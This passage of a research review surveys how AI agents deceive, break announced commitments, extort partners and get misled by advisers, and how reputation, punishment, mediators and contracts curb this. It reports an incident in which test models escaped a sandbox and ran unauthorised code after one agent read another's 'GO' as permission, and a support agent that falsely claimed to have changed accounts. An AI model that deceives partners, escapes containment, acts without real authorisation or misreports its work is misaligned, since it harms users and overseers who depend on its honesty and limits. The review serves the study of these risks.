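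*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication (2019)* describes a similar failure in small games with fixed payoffs, where the programs didn't learn to communicate under any of the payoff tables tried. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, also cites negative results from longer social dilemmas.

Crawford and Sobel's theory allows some communication when the conflict of interest is small. Cao and colleagues took it to rule out communication once interests diverge, and thought their result agreed with it. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) later studied a sender and a receiver whose interests could conflict to different degrees. Programs trained with standard methods learned to communicate when they were only partly in competition, and they communicated more when their interests were closer.

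The robots and the negotiating programs probably differed because of how their signals began. The blue light indicated where food was before any robot used it as a signal, because robots gathered at the food. The negotiators' symbols were meaningless at first, so a program gained nothing by attending to them, and its partner could not use them to mislead it.

Cao and colleagues also trained a program with a community of ten others, some self-interested and some that cared about the joint reward, and then tested it with those that cared about the joint reward. A self-interested program took more from these partners when name tags let it recognise individuals. When the community had only one such partner and the programs could communicate only through proposals, name tags raised the self-interested program's reward from 81% to 96% of the maximum if it moved first, and from 76% to 95% if it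 moved second. Name tags made much less difference to a program that also cared about the joint reward (91% to 95% if it moved first, and 93% to 92% if it moved second). Recognising partners is useful for conditional cooperation, but here it mainly helped a self-interested program exploit them.

### Disguise in a hidden-role game

Programs can also mislead through their actions. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained programs to control soldiers on three teams. Four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, which requires at least two of them to work together. One red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and one neutral green soldier harvests trees. The soldiers can't talk, and the blue and green soldiers can't see which team anyone else is on.

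In half of the training runs, the red soldier received a bonus for acting in ways that would hide its team. The bonus is −log ρ, where

ρ = π*(a) / Σ π_z(a) P(z).

Here π_z(a) is the chance that a soldier from team z would take action a, and π*(a) is the same chance for the soldier's real team. P(z) is an observer's current estimate of the chance that the soldier is on team z. Suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 20% chance that a stranger is red. Red soldiers take a certain action 10% of the time, and others take it 35% of the time. The blue soldier therefore expects the action 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 35% = 30% of the time, so ρ for a red soldier is 10% / 30% = 1/3. Seeing the action lowers the blue soldier's estimate that the stranger is red from 20% to about 7%, and a red soldier that takes it receives a bonus of about 1.1.

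The red soldier learned to disguise itself only when it received this bonus. The bonus reduced the average probability that blue soldiers gave to other players' true teams from 0.71 to 0.62. A blue soldier that only counted how many players each team had would have scored 0.66. But there were only four runs of each kind, and their margins of error overlap. The disguise also helped the red soldier very little. Its average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2, on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is 10.

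The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes deception that designers build into a program's reward from deception that emerges without such a reward. The red soldier's disguise was built in, but the green soldier became increasingly deceptive without ever receiving a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that because the red soldier was pretending to be green, blue soldiers became hostile to anyone who looked green, and the green soldier had to hide its team to survive. If so, one agent's deception can give a neutral agent a reason to deceive as well.

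### A buyer that hides its tastes

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, studied programs that use a model of how a partner thinks to work out how the partner will interpret their actions. The programs deceive by planning ahead with this model rather than by learning through trial and error.

In a simplified version of their game, a buyer values an apple at 1 and an orange at 9. The buyer first walks to one of the fruits and eats it. Walking to the apple lowers the buyer's payoff by 2, and walking to the orange lowers it by 8. A seller sees which fruit the buyer chose and then sets prices for a second purchase. The two prices must add up to 10. The seller doesn't know the buyer's tastes, but it knows that the buyer's two values also add up to 10.

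A naive buyer walks to the orange and gains 9 − 8 = 1. The seller infers that the orange must be worth at least 8 to this buyer and charges just under 8 for the next one. The buyer gains about 1 more, for a total of about 2. A buyer that foresees this walks to the apple instead and loses 1. The seller infers that the buyer may like apples and prices both fruits at 5. The buyer then gains 4 on the orange, for a total of 3.

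A seller that expects this trick stops drawing conclusions when a buyer chooses a fruit that is much closer than the other. It still learns from a buyer that walks to the distant fruit, since a buyer is unlikely to go that far just to bluff. Alon and colleagues found that even a buyer that anticipated this scepticism could do little to mislead the seller.

However, each program was built to assume that its partner was exactly one step less sophisticated than itself, so a sceptical seller would ignore honest information from a naive buyer. Alon and colleagues point to their related work on a repeated game, in which misplaced suspicion made programs stop trusting each other and lose reward.

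### Paying a partner to stay away

Some programs can change what their partners learn by sending them rewards. In *Deception in Social Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) reviews such methods, in which a program's total reward is what it earns from its surroundings plus what other programs send it. These methods can help programs manage shared resources. In a game called Harvest, for example, apples regrow only if enough other apples remain nearby, and programs can reward one another for leaving some.

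Chelărescu warns that a program with an unlimited supply of rewards could give some to the others for staying away from the apples, then keep most of the apples for itself. This is a thought experiment, and the review describes no test of it. In one study it covers, gifts worked best when the giver's own reward fell by the same amount. Under that rule, the program would also lose reward with each gift.

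The program that accepts the payment may not have made a mistake, because its total reward may have gone up. Whoever built it to collect apples may be the one who loses. If the payer can create rewards for nothing, the trick is rather like paying with counterfeit money.

### What training partners teach

Suppose a program buys coffee and learns from its gains and losses whether to open the sacks. As in the earlier inspection game, an inspection costs 1 and an undetected lie costs 20. If sellers lie about fewer than 5% of shipments during training, the program does best by never inspecting. If it then moves to a port where sellers lie about 30% of shipments, it will lose 6 per shipment on average. A program trained in that port would learn to inspect every shipment, and would lose 1 on each if it moved to a port where sellers never lie. The program would do better to learn how to judge each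 seller.

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes close to testing what happens to programs trained only with honest partners. A team of programs first learned to communicate while sharing the same goal. The researchers then stopped the team's learning and trained a self-interested program alongside it, which learned to send messages that served its own reward but hurt the team. The result supports the worry that training only with honest partners leaves programs exploitable, but the team had no chance to adapt once the messages stopped being trustworthy.

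Training a program against copies of itself may not protect it either. Chelărescu points out that such a program learns to resist a deception only if its copies can reproduce that deception.

Training with more varied partners can help programs learn to cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained programs on a prisoner's dilemma lasting 100 rounds. Each program played half its games with another learner and half with partners that followed randomly chosen fixed rules. It wasn't told which kind of partner it had and had to infer this from the partner's moves. Programs trained this way came to cooperate with each other. Programs that trained only with another learner, or that knew from the start what kind of partner they had, ended up defecting.

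Learning to adapt to a partner also created a weakness. Weis and colleagues took a program that had learned to respond well to fixed partners, stopped its training, and trained a new program against it. The new program learned to extort the first, behaving so that the first did best by cooperating even though the extorter took the larger share. When two extorters trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. These programs exchanged no messages, so the experiment shows exploitation rather than deceit. But it suggests that practice with many partners isn't enough to prevent exploitation if none of them is learning to take advantage.

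*Learning to Contest* (2026), a study of free-riding, supports this. After programs trained with an exploiter that didn't learn, the best free-rider scored 1.8–2.2 on an index of how much it could gain at their expense, compared with about 1.2–1.5 after they trained with an exploiter that did learn. Three ways of training with a learning exploiter worked about equally well.

The difference was less clear in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where crewmates try to identify a hidden impostor through discussion. Crewmates still won 51–56% of games after repeated rounds in which impostors trained to beat them, but crewmates that had met only an unchanging impostor were already fairly strong. Crewmates that hadn't seen the murder still tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the impostor.

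A program can't learn much about realistic partners by training with one rewarded only for making a cooperative team fail, because that partner may sabotage the task even at its own expense. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) proposes a general way to prevent this self-sabotage. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) instead lets the adversary choose only among partners that a separate model rates as cooperative, so it can find difficult partners but not saboteurs. A deceiver useful for training would fall between saboteurs and cooperative partners, since it would mislead only when it gained by doing so.

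No experiment seems to have trained some programs only with honest partners and others with a mixture that included deceivers, then compared how the two groups handled false messages from partners they had never met. Language-model agents can't easily show how deception begins, because they have already learned from human writing. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 44% of their stated intentions were dishonest even without permission to lie. *Evolving Deception* (2026) also found that bidding agents deceived by default.

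The hidden-role game gives the best available hint about whether training with deceivers teaches caution or deceit. Blue soldiers that trained against a disguised red soldier took longer to learn to win, but eventually scored about the same as those that hadn't when tested against opponents from both sets of runs. Extra caution may not have helped much because the disguise gained the red soldier so little. The blue soldiers stayed honest because their teammates had to recognise them, whereas the green soldier learned to hide its team because being recognised was dangerous. So meeting deceivers doesn't by itself make a program deceptive. In the experiments with frozen partners, programs learned to manipulate or extort because their partners kept responding in ways that rewarded it.

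## Whether language-model agents keep their word and notice lies

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are less useful than robots for showing where deception comes from. But experiments can show whether a model, as a partner, does what it says it will do and notices when someone is misleading it.

### Promises the models did not choose

Shi and colleagues, in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2. Each model played six single-round games. The prompt gave the rules, what the model had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and the model then chose an action. The researchers assigned all the announcements, including the model's own, so that every model faced the same situations. There was no penalty for breaking an announcement, and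 the rules included an instruction to maximise payout.

On average, the models went against 56.6% of these announcements. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Many of the broken promises did no harm. In one game, three fishermen share a lake and keep whatever they catch, but if they catch more than nine fish in total, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. Suppose the model has announced a catch of two, and the other two players have announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and nobody gets anything. If the model catches only one fish instead, it gets one and the others get four each. The models took 73% of their chances to gain by breaking a promise when this didn't hurt the group, and 38% when the gain came at the group's expense.

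Assigning the announcements also automatically raises the rate at which players break them. In the public-goods game, each player decides how many of five tokens to put into a shared pool, which grows by half and is split equally. A player in a group of five gets back only 0.3 of each token it contributes, so a selfish player contributes nothing. That player breaks its word whenever its assigned announcement is one to five tokens, which happens five times out of six. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both broke their announcements at that rate, 83%. In the game where diners split a bill, they broke exactly half, as a player who always orders the expensive dish would. These two models seem to have worked out the most profitable move and ignored the announcement.

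Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate other models' reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In about half of the cases, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement; this share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. About 16% of all cases received one of the two highest ratings, which were for openly treating the act as a broken promise or for reasoning strategically about it.

Some cases were mistakes. Qwen3-30B, assigned a promise to catch no fish, reasoned that it should keep its commitment, concluded that zero was the best choice, and caught five. The models' explanations were also brief, and some companies filter the reasoning they release, so a model may have considered its promise without mentioning it. Still, a partner who relies on the announcement has about as much trouble whether the model forgets its promise or plans to break it.

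### Ten rounds with a private plan

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the agents choose their own announcements. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick, played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing any earlier ones, and then acted. It also rated its trust in each of the others, and saw those ratings again when it planned the next round.

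The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteering, where one must give up a reward or all lose | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
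| Weakest link | 15% | 0% | 25% |

None of the three models is simply honest or dishonest. Claude's perfect record comes from a game in which players gain nothing by lying. In this weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from zero to five and earns three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. A player who plans to make little effort gains nothing when the others make more, just as a hare hunter in the original stag hunt gains nothing when the partner hunts the stag. Claude's agents promised full effort, delivered it every time and earned the maximum of 5. GPT's agents also mostly kept their word but earned only 0.62 on average, presumably because they promised so little.

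When agents broke their word, they had often stated in their private plans that they would. In the games where agents broke their word most often, they had planned more than 90% of these breaches. GPT's agents in the volunteering game were an exception, having planned only 4.5% of theirs. They mostly changed course after hearing what the others would do, which breaks a promise but doesn't show an earlier intention to deceive.

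The plans are useful evidence because they predicted what the agents did, but they are still text that a model wrote on request. The prompt also asked each agent separately what it planned to do and what it would announce, which may have suggested to the agents that the two could differ.

Some agents became more honest with experience. Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round of the dinner game, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. The share of announcements that GPT's agents broke fell from 97% to 5% in the public-goods game but rose from 10% to 33% in the volunteering game. Llama's agents hardly changed in the dinner game.

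### The dinner bill

The dinner game, the restaurant case from earlier, shows why we can't judge from a high rate of broken promises whether a group cooperates. The five diners get 3 each if all order the cheap dish and 2 each if all order the expensive one, but every diner is tempted to order the expensive one.

| Model | Usually announced | Usually ordered | Broke its word | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
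| GPT-5.2 | Cheap | Expensive | 97% | 2.00 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Expensive | Cheap | 98% | 2.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after round one | Expensive | Expensive | 19% | 2.00 |

The GPT and Llama agents broke their word about equally often, but the Llama agents cooperated almost perfectly. The Claude agents became fairly honest but no more cooperative, because they stopped saying they would order the cheap dish and kept ordering the expensive one.

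The agents' own ratings didn't reflect this either. Llama's agents gave one another an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, where 1 meant that a partner would definitely defect or lie, even though those partners ordered the cheap dish in nearly every round. An agent that judged the others by what they ordered, rather than by whether their orders matched their words, would have found them very cooperative.

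Honesty and cooperation can also rise together. In the public-goods game, the share of announcements that Claude's agents broke fell from 100% to 8%, while their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50. GPT's agents became just as honest in that game, but their average payoff ended at 5.03, close to what players get when nobody contributes.

### Different models at the same table

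Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. In the dinner game, a Llama agent that joined four GPT agents and was the first to announce earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. A Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 5.99, while they earned about 1.95. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Claude and GPT agents who ate together all earned about 2.00 because they all ordered the expensive dish.

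Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats "I'll order the cheap dish" as a commitment and orders it too, while GPT and Claude treat the announcement as non-binding. In support of this, Llama did even worse when it announced last, after receiving everyone else's announcements. Its payoff among the GPT agents fell from 0.82 to 0.23.

This can't be the whole explanation, because in the all-Llama groups everyone announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. An agent that matched its partners' announcements would have ordered the expensive dish. The payoffs show that Llama cooperated less with partners who didn't cooperate, but didn't stop altogether. An agent that orders the cheap dish while the other four order the expensive one gets −1.80, and it gets 2.00 if it joins them. An average of 0.82 therefore means that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT. The same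 calculation gives 52% with Claude, compared with nearly every round among other Llama agents.

One model can earn far more than another without exploiting it. In the bar game, a Claude agent earned 7.40 while the four Llama agents with it earned 0.04. Claude took nothing from them, because the Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed at home, even when they played only with each other. In the dinner game, however, Claude's gain came from the Llama agents' earnings. A company that had tested Llama only with copies of itself would have seen an almost ideal partner and had no warning of these losses.

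### What these rates can't tell us

The games removed most of the reasons for keeping a promise. The agents faced no fine for breaking one, they were prompted to maximise their own outcome, and the one-shot games had no later round in which losing a partner's trust would matter. People don't do well under such conditions either, as the students in the Barcelona prisoner's dilemma showed. So the rates are poor estimates of how often these models would break a commitment to a customer or a colleague.

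These results do show that an agent's behavior in one game is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Llama broke about one announcement in ten in the fishing game, but did so far more often in the dinner game. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with newer models, which may behave quite differently.

### Empty threats and vague answers

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* describes a game with more ways to mislead. Twenty agents running on GPT-5-mini managed industry and armies, and could attack their neighbours to seize industry. They all lost if they used up a shared natural resource. Each turn, an agent could announce whom it would attack next, if anyone. These announcements were false 44% of the time when agents had not been given permission to lie, and 65% of the time when they had.

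Most of the false announcements were empty threats, or threats against one neighbour followed by an attack on another. Permission to lie doubled the second kind, from 17% to 34% of all announcements. Only 0.4–2% of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack. That is somewhat reassuring, since a neighbour has most reason to fear this lie. But the risk to a neighbour depends on the share of peace promises that were false, which this figure doesn't measure.

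The count also includes changes of mind. An agent might sincerely announce an attack, then decide against it after seeing its target build up an army. Even so, the announcements seem to have affected the game. The shared resource ran out in 7% of runs with announcements and 40% of runs without them, but 35% of agents survived to the end with announcements, compared with 65% without.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what deceivers say by running 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*. In the game, crew members try to finish tasks and vote out hidden impostors, while the impostors try to kill them without getting caught. All the players used Llama 3.2, which was already an old model when the study came out. Another model sorted the deceptive statements into types. It labelled 2.2% of them outright false and 91.2% vague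 or evasive, such as a player saying it had been near a room but hadn't really seen what happened.

The deceptive game character that Starace and colleagues studied also relied far more on misdirection than on fabrication. The two studies suggest that a partner who only checks statements for falsehoods will miss most of what language models do to mislead. The *Among Us* figure calls for some caution, though, because innocent players who didn't see much also sound vague. Two human coders agreed on the type of deception in only 73% of a sample of statements.

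Vagueness also didn't help the impostors win. Games with more vague statements had more votes that expelled a player, which Milkowski and Weninger take as a sign that impostors become more evasive under suspicion. Game length may explain part of this correlation, since longer games leave time for more votes and more talk.

### Taking advice from a liar

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents influenced one another through an improvised message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not damage real systems without permission. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission and ran unauthorised code. It is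 unclear whether the second agent meant to mislead anyone, but the first seems never to have asked whether the second had the right to give permission.

Robinson and colleagues studied this kind of gullibility with 24 tasks. In some, an agent had to find a safe download among real websites that spread viruses. In others, it had to choose the best second-hand offer without falling for a scam, or pick the one code change out of four that fixed a security flaw. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. An adviser running on GPT-5 knew the right answer and sent suggestions, with hidden instructions either to help or to mislead.

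Without an adviser, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks. Good advice raised this to 91%, and misleading advice lowered it to about 31%. The harm depended on the task as well as the model. Misleading advice reduced Claude Opus 4.8's success by 75 percentage points on website tasks but by only 10 on code tasks. There were four website tasks, so individual figures like these are rough.

Agents that were better at a task without advice were not clearly better at resisting bad advice. The correlation was 0.28 across 18 combinations of model and task type, too few to rule out a moderate link.

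The agents could often tell good advice from bad when asked. In a further experiment, they rated each suggested action on a scale from −1 (would defeat the purpose of the task) to 1 (the best possible action). Helpful suggestions received 0.54 on average and misleading ones −0.47. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents could judge the advice but didn't use this ability because they trusted the adviser too readily.

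That may be a little harsh, because the instructions described the messages as suggestions from an outside adviser and didn't hint that the adviser might be hostile. People also tend to believe what they hear until something makes them suspicious. But an agent that picks among real scams should perhaps need less of a hint, especially when it could recognise the bad suggestions by looking at them directly.

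### The cost of over-suspicion

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a prompt warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The second, which they call a vigilance harness, uses separate copies of the model. One copy identifies the action the adviser recommends, another rates that action without reading the adviser's message, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The harness then uses a formula to choose between the adviser's choice and the agent's own.

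Combining the averages they report gives these approximate success rates:

| | Adviser helps | Adviser misleads |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 71% | 71% |
| Advice without a safeguard | 91% | 31% |
| Advice with a warning | 76% | 49% |
| Advice through the harness | 74% | 67% |

Both remedies reduced the harm from bad advice, and the harness did so far more than the other did, but both also removed most of the benefit of good advice. The harness kept only about 3 of the 20 points that an honest adviser could add, so its results look much like those of an agent with no adviser.

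How much suspicion is worthwhile depends on how many advisers are honest. Good advice adds about 20 points and bad advice removes about 41, so by the threshold rule that Tomas used for Mara, following advice beats ignoring it if more than 41 / (20 + 41), or about 67%, of advisers are honest. On these averages, the harness is the best choice only if between about 61% and 68% of advisers are honest. The agent does better to follow the advice above that range and ignore it below. The warning is never the best choice. These boundaries are rough because there were so few tasks, but a safeguard that works very well against liars can clearly do worse than following all advice when most partners are honest.

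The formula shows why so little good advice gets through. The harness keeps a trust score for the adviser, λ, which starts at 0.5, and compares it with τ, the agent's own expected success rate. If the adviser and the agent disagree, the agent follows the advice only when λ is greater than τ. After one suggestion with a positive rating v, and with the settings in the experiment, the score becomes

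λ = 0.5 + 0.25v².

A good suggestion with the average rating of 0.54 raises λ to only 0.57. If the agent expects to succeed 70% of the time by itself, v would have to be at least 0.89 for the agent to change its mind. The second-hand offers and the code changes each involved a single decision, so an honest adviser had no chance to build trust. The harness might do better in a long relationship, where λ could rise with each good suggestion.

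### Telling a correction from a trick

When a user says that an agent's answer is wrong, the agent should change its answer if the user is right and keep it if the user is mistaken or trying to trick it. A test that counted only how often the agent abandons correct answers would make a stubborn agent look vigilant, because one that never changes its answers would get the best score.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measure the two things separately, using signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. H is how often the agent gives way when the user is right, and F is how often it gives way when the user is wrong. The function z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. Discrimination is then

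d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and reluctance to give way is

c = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

Suppose one agent gives way 84% of the time when the user is right and 50% when the user is wrong, while another gives way 50% and 16% of the time, respectively. The two are equally good at telling corrections from tricks, with a d′ of about 1 for both. The second looks much harder to manipulate only because it is more reluctant to give way at all, with c at about 0.5 compared with −0.5 for the first.

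Basta and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-6 Luna and its higher-reasoning version Luna Pro, three sizes of Ministral 3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, they first found questions it consistently got right and questions it consistently got wrong. Simulated users then argued for a different answer by disagreeing, claiming expertise, repeating themselves or citing a source. The sources were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, but the models couldn't look them up.

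Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. Citing a source made five of the seven models more willing to give way and made four of them worse at discriminating, while stronger wording had little effect. Telling models to change an answer only on evidence they could check mainly changed how willing they were to give way, and it improved discrimination for only one of them. As with the warning in the experiment with advisers, telling an agent to be careful may change how much it believes without improving its choice of whom to believe.

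One difficulty is that the users were right about some questions and wrong about others. A model that holds its wrong answers less firmly than its correct ones will change its answer more often when the user is right, even if it can't recognise a good correction. Basta and colleagues therefore treat d′ as a measure of how the models behaved on these questions, not as proof that they recognised valid corrections.

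How easily a model gave way in an argument also didn't predict whether it would break a rule. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents who could change an account only if the system had verified the user. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including some that readily abandoned correct answers. Ministral 3B broke it mainly when users claimed authority, and Ministral 8B told users that it had made changes when it hadn't. The rule probably helped because the agents only had to check whether the system had verified the user, not judge whether the user sounded honest.

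### Do lying and detecting lies improve together?

Studies from 2025 suggest that language models were improving faster at deceiving than at detecting deception, so a new generation may not be able to protect itself against its own kind. Milkowski and Weninger cite work by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, also based on *Among Us*, in which models built for reasoning were often very good at deceiving but worse at detecting it. Curvo's *The Traitors* (2025), a simulation of a game about betrayal, reached a similar result. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* summarises that result as skill at deception growing and spreading faster than skill at detection.

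Games of this kind can make deceivers look more skilled than they are. In Milkowski and Weninger's games, impostors won more often than the crew, but how they deceived had no measurable effect on who won. An impostor only has to stay hidden, while the crew has to identify the right player and agree on a vote. A fairer test would put the same model in both roles and compare how receivers respond to its lies and to honest messages sent from the same position.

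The more recent experiments suggest that detection depends on both ability and habit. The GPT-6 models were better than the older and smaller ones at telling corrections from tricks, which is some evidence that the ability is improving. But the agents with a dishonest adviser followed its suggestions even though they could rate them fairly well. A more capable model may therefore remain easy to fool if nothing prompts it to use that ability. Neither experiment measured how well the same models deceive. Neither included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, so it is still unknown whether the gap has closed in the strongest public models.

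## Rules, penalties and verification that keep partners honest

Tomas would have less need to spot lies if the market's rules left Mara nothing to gain by lying. Rules can't do much about the first two steps of the argument, because traders will still work for their own benefit and want somewhat different things. But rules might remove the gain from misleading (step 3) or from merely seeming cooperative (step 4), or make checking so easy and reliable that lies stop working (step 5).

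### A good name as collateral

Dafoe and colleagues describe a reputation as an asset that the owner can put up as collateral. Suppose Mara gains 5 by selling a damp shipment as dry, but buyers find out half the time, and she then loses a reputation worth 30 in future sales. On average, lying leaves her 10 worse off than honesty would. Reputation therefore removes the gain in step 3, but it strengthens step 4, because a valuable record is also worth faking.

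If ten real buyers have rated Mara and four of them complained, her score is 60%. She can raise it to 87%, or 26 out of 30, by inventing twenty buyers who praise her. She can also drop her name after a lie and return under a new one, which loses her nothing if buyers treat newcomers as well as established sellers. Buyers could pay newcomers 2 less on each of their first ten shipments, so that a new name costs 20 and the lie leaves her 5 worse off on average. But honest newcomers would lose the same 20, and a lie worth 45 would still be profitable.

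New identities are probably a bigger problem with software agents because they are easy to duplicate, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that AI research could help verify who an agent is. That would make it harder to change names, but not harder to buy praise from real accounts.

### Punishing false signals

Someone can also punish a liar directly, but punishing usually takes effort. In one model described earlier, investigators died out because verification lowered their payoff. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) avoids this problem with a model in which punishers benefit from punishing. Paper wasps, whose facial markings signal how aggressive they are, inspired the model.

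It has 3,000 agents in three castes. Strong agents start with 100 units of resources, middle ones with 75 and weak ones with 50. Each agent signals a caste, and 85% of agents start out signalling a false one. When two agents meet, one sees the other's signal and decides whether to fight or flee. The higher caste wins a fight, and within a caste the richer agent wins. Losers forfeit more if their own signals were false:

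| Winner's caste | Share taken from an honest loser | Share taken from a dishonest loser |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 25% | 50% |
| Middle | 50% | 75% |
| Strong | 75% | 100% |

An agent that falls below a tenth of its starting resources dies. Its replacement copies the signalling habit of the richer of two randomly chosen agents from the same caste.

In Clark and Kimbrough's model, lying had almost disappeared after two million encounters. When they halved the model's four main settings, lying still disappeared from the middle caste, but about a third of the strong agents went on lying. These liars were three to four times as rich as honest strong agents. When the settings were cut to a tenth of their original values, the share of liars in the strong caste didn't fall at all.

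Strong liars probably survive because only other strong agents can beat them, so few opponents can punish them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of punishment, however, because halving the settings also halved the agents' starting resources, the loss from fleeing and the share that winners took from honest losers. The model also reveals every lie after a fight, so it leaves out an effect seen in the inspection game, where heavier penalties can lead receivers to check less.

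### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their agreements. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, gave programs that had learned to play without talking a formal way to make agreements about the next turn. Two programs could agree not to attack each other in one version, and on the exact moves each would make in the other.

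Kramár and colleagues found that when agreements were binding, programs that negotiated won up to 2.5 times as often as those that did not. They then allowed some programs to break agreements. The more sophisticated of these assumed that a partner would keep its word and looked for the best move against that partner. They won two to three times as often as programs that kept trusting them.

One defence was to stop negotiating with any program that had broken an agreement. A stronger one was to punish it. Punishing programs chose the move with the highest value of

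(own chance of winning) − (agreement-breaker's chance of winning).

Suppose one move gives the punisher a 20% chance of winning and the breaker 25%, while another gives the punisher 17% and the breaker 10%. The punisher picks the second, lowering its own chance by 3 percentage points to lower the breaker's by 15. When punishers outnumbered breakers, the breakers won less often than the punishers.

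Kramár and colleagues next tuned a breaker to play against six punishers. It kept every agreement until a turn when it had enough to gain by breaking one and the others had become too weak to retaliate.

| | Agreements not to attack | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
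| Games with a break that the breaker won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over punishers in how often it won | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Punishment therefore made almost everything the programs told each other true, and left the program that broke agreements with only a small advantage. But the few broken agreements came when they could decide the game and, as with the strong wasps, when nobody could do much about the lie. A program that had been honest for eighty turns could still break an agreement.

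Punishing also reduces the punisher's own chances, so when many players break agreements, a punisher has a reason to stop punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers was only close to an equilibrium. They suggested that repeated games against the same opponents, reputation or something like a court might make it more stable. The programs they studied in 2022 exchanged fixed proposals and didn't learn during the experiments, except for the one that broke agreements, which was tuned.

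### Mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements for getting language models to cooperate. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, played four games with instructions to maximise their own points. One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

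A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who delegates the decision to it. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate if both players delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If your partner delegates, you get 2 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting yourself. If your partner defects without delegating, you get 1 whether you delegate or defect. So delegating never leaves you worse off than defecting.

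A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 2. The defector's 3 falls to 1 and the cooperator's 0 rises to 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would have this effect. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, the models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts, then voted on which to use.

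The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the average after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' earlier partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 32% | not measured |
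| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Reputation did badly even though all the records were true. The models did slightly worse with the fuller records, which in principle should help because they can show whether a partner defected out of greed or to punish a cheat. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. If that held in a market, a fresh identity would be worth more than a good record. But partners without a history appeared at the start of play, when the models may have been more willing to cooperate with any partner.

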